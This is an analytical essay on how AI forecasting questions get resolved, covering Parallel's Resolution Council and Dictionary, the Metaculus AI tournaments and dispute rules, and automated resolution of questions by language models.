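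The trial shows that some forecasters can predict a careful judge's verdicts. It can't show whether they did so by understanding history or Van Nostrand, because there was no independent answer to compare with her verdicts. The organisers checked her consistency by having her spend three more hours on each of two claims and reconsider the others a week later. They found her highly consistent, though her verdicts could still have been wrong. They proposed repeating the trial with questions whose answers were already known, which would be a better test.

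Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' comments, with their probabilities and opinions removed, before she judged. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, acknowledges that this could make forecasts self-fulfilling. The council's briefings carried a similar risk if Parallel drew on forecasters' arguments to write them.

A commenter on that post raised a deeper objection. In an ordinary prediction market, the outcome determines who was right, so people with good information can expect a reward for it. When a judge decides, people with private information have to worry that the judge will never find it, and nobody gets a reward for pointing out that the judge is biased. The problem of private information applies strongly to AI, where a company's staff may know about results that outside researchers have not seen. The commenter suggested paying people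 according to how useful their research seemed instead. One of the organisers replied that this would be more flexible, but that forecasters benefit from competing and from seeing the group's current estimate, and that a standard process is easier to measure and improve.

The organisers also considered several remedies. Forecasters could predict the judge's answer and also give their own. Someone who predicts the judge well but disagrees with the judge probably knows something the judge doesn't. Other ideas were to use several judges, to score judges on how well they predict their own later opinions, and to publish rubrics or detailed reasons. The organisers were wary of relying too much on rubrics, because judges are meant to supply opinions that written criteria can't capture. The council already had several judges, but its rule about reasons conflicted with the idea of publishing detailed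 ones.

Judging only a random sample of questions, as in the trial, could have reduced the council's costs. If forecasters don't know which tenth of 100 questions the panel will judge, they have reason to forecast all of them carefully, although the other 90 never get a verdict. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* considers how to divide money between forecasters and a trusted judge ten years later, and suggests that organisers can often spend little on the judge.

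### How far to trust a majority

Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵, or about 94%. A forecaster who knows the true answer then does best by giving it a probability of 94%, for an expected Brier score of about 0.055. With a single judge, the best forecast is 80% and the expected score is 0.16. Lower scores are better, so judges' mistakes hurt good forecasters much less when there is a panel.

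But the council's members would read the same briefing and the same published papers, so they would probably share some mistakes. Suppose something misleads all five members in 10% of cases, they err independently in the rest, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 89% of the time, and adding more members cannot raise this above 90%. Parallel's plan to recruit from different organisations and fields would help somewhat. Having members vote before discussing the question, or giving them briefings written by different people, might have helped more.

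### A one-year council and longer questions

The council's first round was to last about a year, but the exam question would run longer, and the Dictionary's sample question about high-level machine intelligence ran until 2029. The pledge committed members to a date, but over several years people change jobs and lose interest, and some may join the companies whose systems they would have to judge.

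The council itself becomes a trivial pathway if nobody is left to vote. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a council would say yes but thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will still exist. If a missing verdict counts as no, the right forecast is 40%, which reflects uncertainty about Parallel as well as about AI. Annulling the question is better, because the forecaster can then announce 80% and is not penalized if the council disappears. But years of forecasting may then never be scored. A long-running question would need conditions that name a successor to the council, or some other fallback, from the start.

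## What became of the projects, and how later forecasters settled such questions

### Traces of use

No verdict by the Resolution Council is known, so Parallel may never have had to decide who would take over after the first year. There is also no known forecasting question with a Dictionary tag outside Parallel's own pages. Some people may still have used the tools. Projects could keep their requests private when they submitted questions through the form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, and the questions on Metaculus AI never appeared on the main Metaculus site, where people would have been most likely to notice a tag.

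The Dictionary's release history is better evidence. Version 0.3.0 was the latest release when Lagerros and Goldhaber announced the Dictionary, three weeks before they announced the council. Parallel still listed it as the latest in October 2025, with version 1.0 in preparation. Parallel had planned to publish the council's verdicts in the Dictionary, so the lack of a new release means that none were published there in those six years, even if the council did vote on something. Any work David Manheim did after Parallel named him the Dictionary's active developer didn't lead to a new release.

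The clearest overlap is with Metaculus AI, whose users helped write the Dictionary and had forecast on several of the questions in the database. This was hardly independent uptake, since Lagerros had a role at Metaculus before the tools came out and announced the results of a prize there in February 2019, in *AI Fermi Prize Round 1 winners* (jacobklagerros, 2019).

The best figures for the Metaculus AI site come from *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Of the questions the site ran in late 2019 and early 2020, 34 had resolved. There were 23 binary questions and 11 continuous ones, in which forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible values. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their average log score on the continuous questions was 1.766, compared with 0.701 in a later and larger tournament. Higher scores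 are better, and spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

The better score is weak evidence that better wording helped, because 11 questions are very few and both the questions and the crowd differed between the two tournaments. Prieto also doesn't report how many questions on the earlier site failed to resolve because of their wording, which would be better evidence of whether shared definitions had helped.

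Forecasters still needed definitions. By June 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on Metaculus's question about the date of artificial general intelligence, a term with no entry in version 0.3.0 of the Dictionary.

### Questions tied to published figures

The later tournament began in 2019, when Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for forecasters. Its questions fell into four groups:

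- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies;
- the number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning;
- computing power, such as the total capacity of the 500 fastest supercomputers;
- the best results on machine learning benchmarks.

Most of these questions don't need an expert panel, because the writer picks a figure that somebody already publishes and asks what it will be on a given date. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions, or 62%, had resolved unambiguously. Some of the other 42 were probably not yet due, since the questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead. Prieto gives no breakdown of the 42, so the share of unusable questions could be anything from zero to 38%.

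Published figures make a question easier to settle without dispute, but the question can still have trivial pathways, because the figures may have little to do with what people wanted to know. Prieto was unsure how some of the figures related to AI progress at all. The fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some have no graphics chips, which AI developers rely on. The number of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

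Whether the forecasters looked too cautious or too optimistic about AI also depended on which figures they were asked to predict. Prieto found no sign of bias in either direction across all the resolved questions, but the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the pattern may not hold for later years.

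Overall accuracy was modest. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than an even spread of probability. The 70% figure is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three. The unlikely totals (2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12) come up in the other third of throws. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus and makes the comparison with its other questions somewhat unfair.

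Prieto found no sign that forecasts improved with more forecasters, at least between 25 and 100 per question. If that holds generally, a platform could spread the same people over more questions without losing much accuracy. It would need to if Lagerros and Goldhaber are right that the work ahead involves at least 1,400 questions. Metaculus had resolved 152 AI questions in total by 2023, according to an analysis that Prieto cites.

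### Judging what a lab could have done

Others did try the kind of counterfactual judgement that Parallel wanted from its council. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers forecast when machines would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. A task counted as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year, whether or not any lab had tried. Scoring the forecasts in 2023 therefore required judging whether each task was feasible.

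The one-year limit is more precise than "sufficiently competent lab" in the mathematics exam question, because it restricts how long the lab may work. But it sets no budget, and the cost of a year's work at a top lab could vary enormously.

Readers disputed some of the judgements, including those on StarCraft, translation and school essays. People could easily disagree about such tasks. A program might beat strong StarCraft players while receiving information about the game in a form that no human player gets. The quality of a translation varies with the languages and the text, and an essay's grade depends on who marks it.

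A dispute over a verdict matters more when the forecast was more confident. If a forecaster gave a task 80% and the verdict changes from yes to no, the average Brier score over 32 tasks rises by about 0.019, and three such reversals raise it by about 0.056. A forecast of 50% gets the same score either way. If a panel of judges had published its vote counts, readers would have seen which verdicts were close, though the disagreement would have remained.

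### A second council on paper

Open Philanthropy also commissioned *Long list of AI questions* in 2023. Many of its questions refer to a "resolution council", which is described in a separate document. *Long list of AI questions* explains that this would make the questions more resolvable if somebody had a council willing to do the work of reaching a subjective judgement.

That condition is also indirect evidence about the 2019 council. If the council had been taking requests from any forecasting project, as Parallel intended, the writers could have sent it their questions instead of outlining a council of their own. The two plans share a name and a purpose, which suggests a connection, but "resolution council" is an obvious name for such a body.

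The writers separated questions that suited a forecasting tournament from those they thought could not be resolved with reasonable effort. They admitted that this line was fairly arbitrary and said it depended on the platform. They thought fewer of the questions would suit Metaculus, which asks for rigorous criteria, than Manifold, a prediction market site with looser standards. Lagerros and Goldhaber had tried to make hard questions usable by any forecasting project, while the 2023 writers were prepared to choose a platform that would accept the questions unchanged.

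*AI safety forecasting questions* also suggests paying a group of experienced forecasters, such as Samotsvety, to forecast on questions that nobody could resolve. The client would get a considered probability without waiting for a verdict. But the forecasters would never find out whether they had been right, so the client would have to trust them based on their record on other questions.

### How Metaculus handles disputes

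Metaculus now has Resolution Councils of its own, although it doesn't mention the 2019 council in describing them. It uses them for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform for impact. A council may be a group or a single person. The resolution criteria list the members, who choose the resolution that best fits the question. If a member isn't available to resolve the question, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

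This last rule deals with the weakness of Parallel's one-year council, at least for as long as Metaculus exists. But naming the judges in advance gives forecasters a reason to study them, especially when there is only one judge.

An earlier Metaculus contest, the 20/20 Insight Prediction Contest, required its organisers to put contested cases to at least three independent people who did not know who the participants were or what the organisers hoped to find. One question was whether the Democrats would win a majority in the US Senate. They won 50 of the 100 seats and gained control through the vice president's casting vote, but the criteria required 51 seats, and the resolution followed that literal wording. Blinding the judges makes it harder for them to favour anybody, but they must still decide whether to follow the wording or the intent.

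Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve ordinary questions. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to leave little room for discretion and to say what should happen if a source disappears. Metaculus rejects any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. A council verdict would have taken 10 to 18 times as long, by Parallel's estimates. Most counterfactual questions would presumably fail the 15-minute test.

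Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't say how to treat them. Under this rule, a dispute over whether the General Motors case counted as nationalizing an AI lab would probably end in annulment. Until April 2023, Metaculus called both cases ambiguous.

Metaculus also warns against questions that can realistically end only in a yes or an annulment. Suppose a question asks whether any lab has secretly built a certain system. A leak could prove that one had, but it is hard to imagine what would prove that none had. If Metaculus annuls the question whenever no proof appears, forecasters lose points only when it resolves yes. Their loss is then (1 − p)², where p is the probability they gave to yes, so their best forecast is the highest number the platform allows,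 whatever they believe. The question about the end of the world can be scored only if the answer is no, so the best forecast there is the lowest number allowed.

Metaculus asks forecasters to report unclear criteria while a question is open, and it requires stronger evidence for problems first raised after the question closes. This makes it harder for a forecaster to notice a flaw and mention it only after losing. Administrators may clarify an open question, but they try not to change its meaning, since people have already forecast on it. They can also correct a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time.

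When a source changes its method, administrators use the new figures if they consider the change minor. If the change is substantial, they generally look for figures produced by the old method or for a similar source, and they annul the question if they find neither. A rule like this would have helped with the list of occupations behind the Dictionary's definition of HLMI, because a judge could have kept to the old list after a major revision without working out what Parallel would have wanted.

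The Metaculus FAQ serves as a very small dictionary, defining "credible source" and "before [date X]" for use in any question on the platform. It used to define "by [date X]" instead, and a note records the change. The definitions have no version numbers, so a writer can't cite an earlier wording as they could with a Dictionary tag. This is probably good enough for two fairly stable phrases. Metaculus tells writers to define all other terms themselves, so each writer still has to do most of the work that Parallel hoped to do once.

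Some questions are annulled despite these procedures. Metaculus annulled one on when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. By then 185 people had forecast on it, and their last combined estimate was August 2032. Narrower questions on much the same subject were open in June 2026, including one on when language models would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The combined estimate for that question was February 2028. Progress on one benchmark is easier to check, but the gap of more than four years suggests that forecasters did not treat the two questions as equivalent.

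### Resolution by language models

By 2026, software could do much of the routine work of writing and resolving questions. The paper that argued for producing questions at scale describes an automated system that used language models to search the web, write 1,499 questions on diverse real-world subjects and resolve them several months later. The system wrote about three times as many questions as the Good Judgment Project answered in four years.

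Its developers estimated that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. If both rates hold for the full set, about 60 questions were flawed and about 75 resolutions were wrong. By comparison, Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. The share with flawed wording may well be higher, because an ambiguous question can still be resolved if the ambiguity turns out not to affect the answer.

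A 5% error rate in resolving questions affects good forecasters' scores most. Suppose the errors are random, and one forecaster gives the true outcome a 90% probability while another gives it 60%. With perfect resolution, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16. With errors in 5% of cases, their expected scores are 0.05 and 0.17, so the better forecaster's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12.

The developers also tested forecasting agents on the questions. Gemini 3 Pro got a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 got 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.179, so the more capable models did better. This is some evidence that the resolutions were sound, because a better forecaster would have no advantage if they were random. It is weaker evidence against shared mistakes, because a forecasting model could score better by misreading a news story in the same way as the model that resolved the question.

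Metaculus itself has been slower to let AI resolve its questions. A question there on whether AI would be doing so resolved as no for 2025, and by June 2026 forecasters put the chance at 70% for 2030.

A system like this goes a long way towards meeting the need for large numbers of questions, but it handles easier questions than the council did. The system's questions were meant to be verifiable within months, so a search could usually find the answer. If someone asked it whether a lab could have built a superhuman Othello agent with 2020 technology, there would be no result to look up. It could still give an opinion, and several models could vote in minutes on what would have taken Parallel's researchers hours. But we could infer little about those votes from the 95% accuracy figure, because accuracy can only be measured against known answers.
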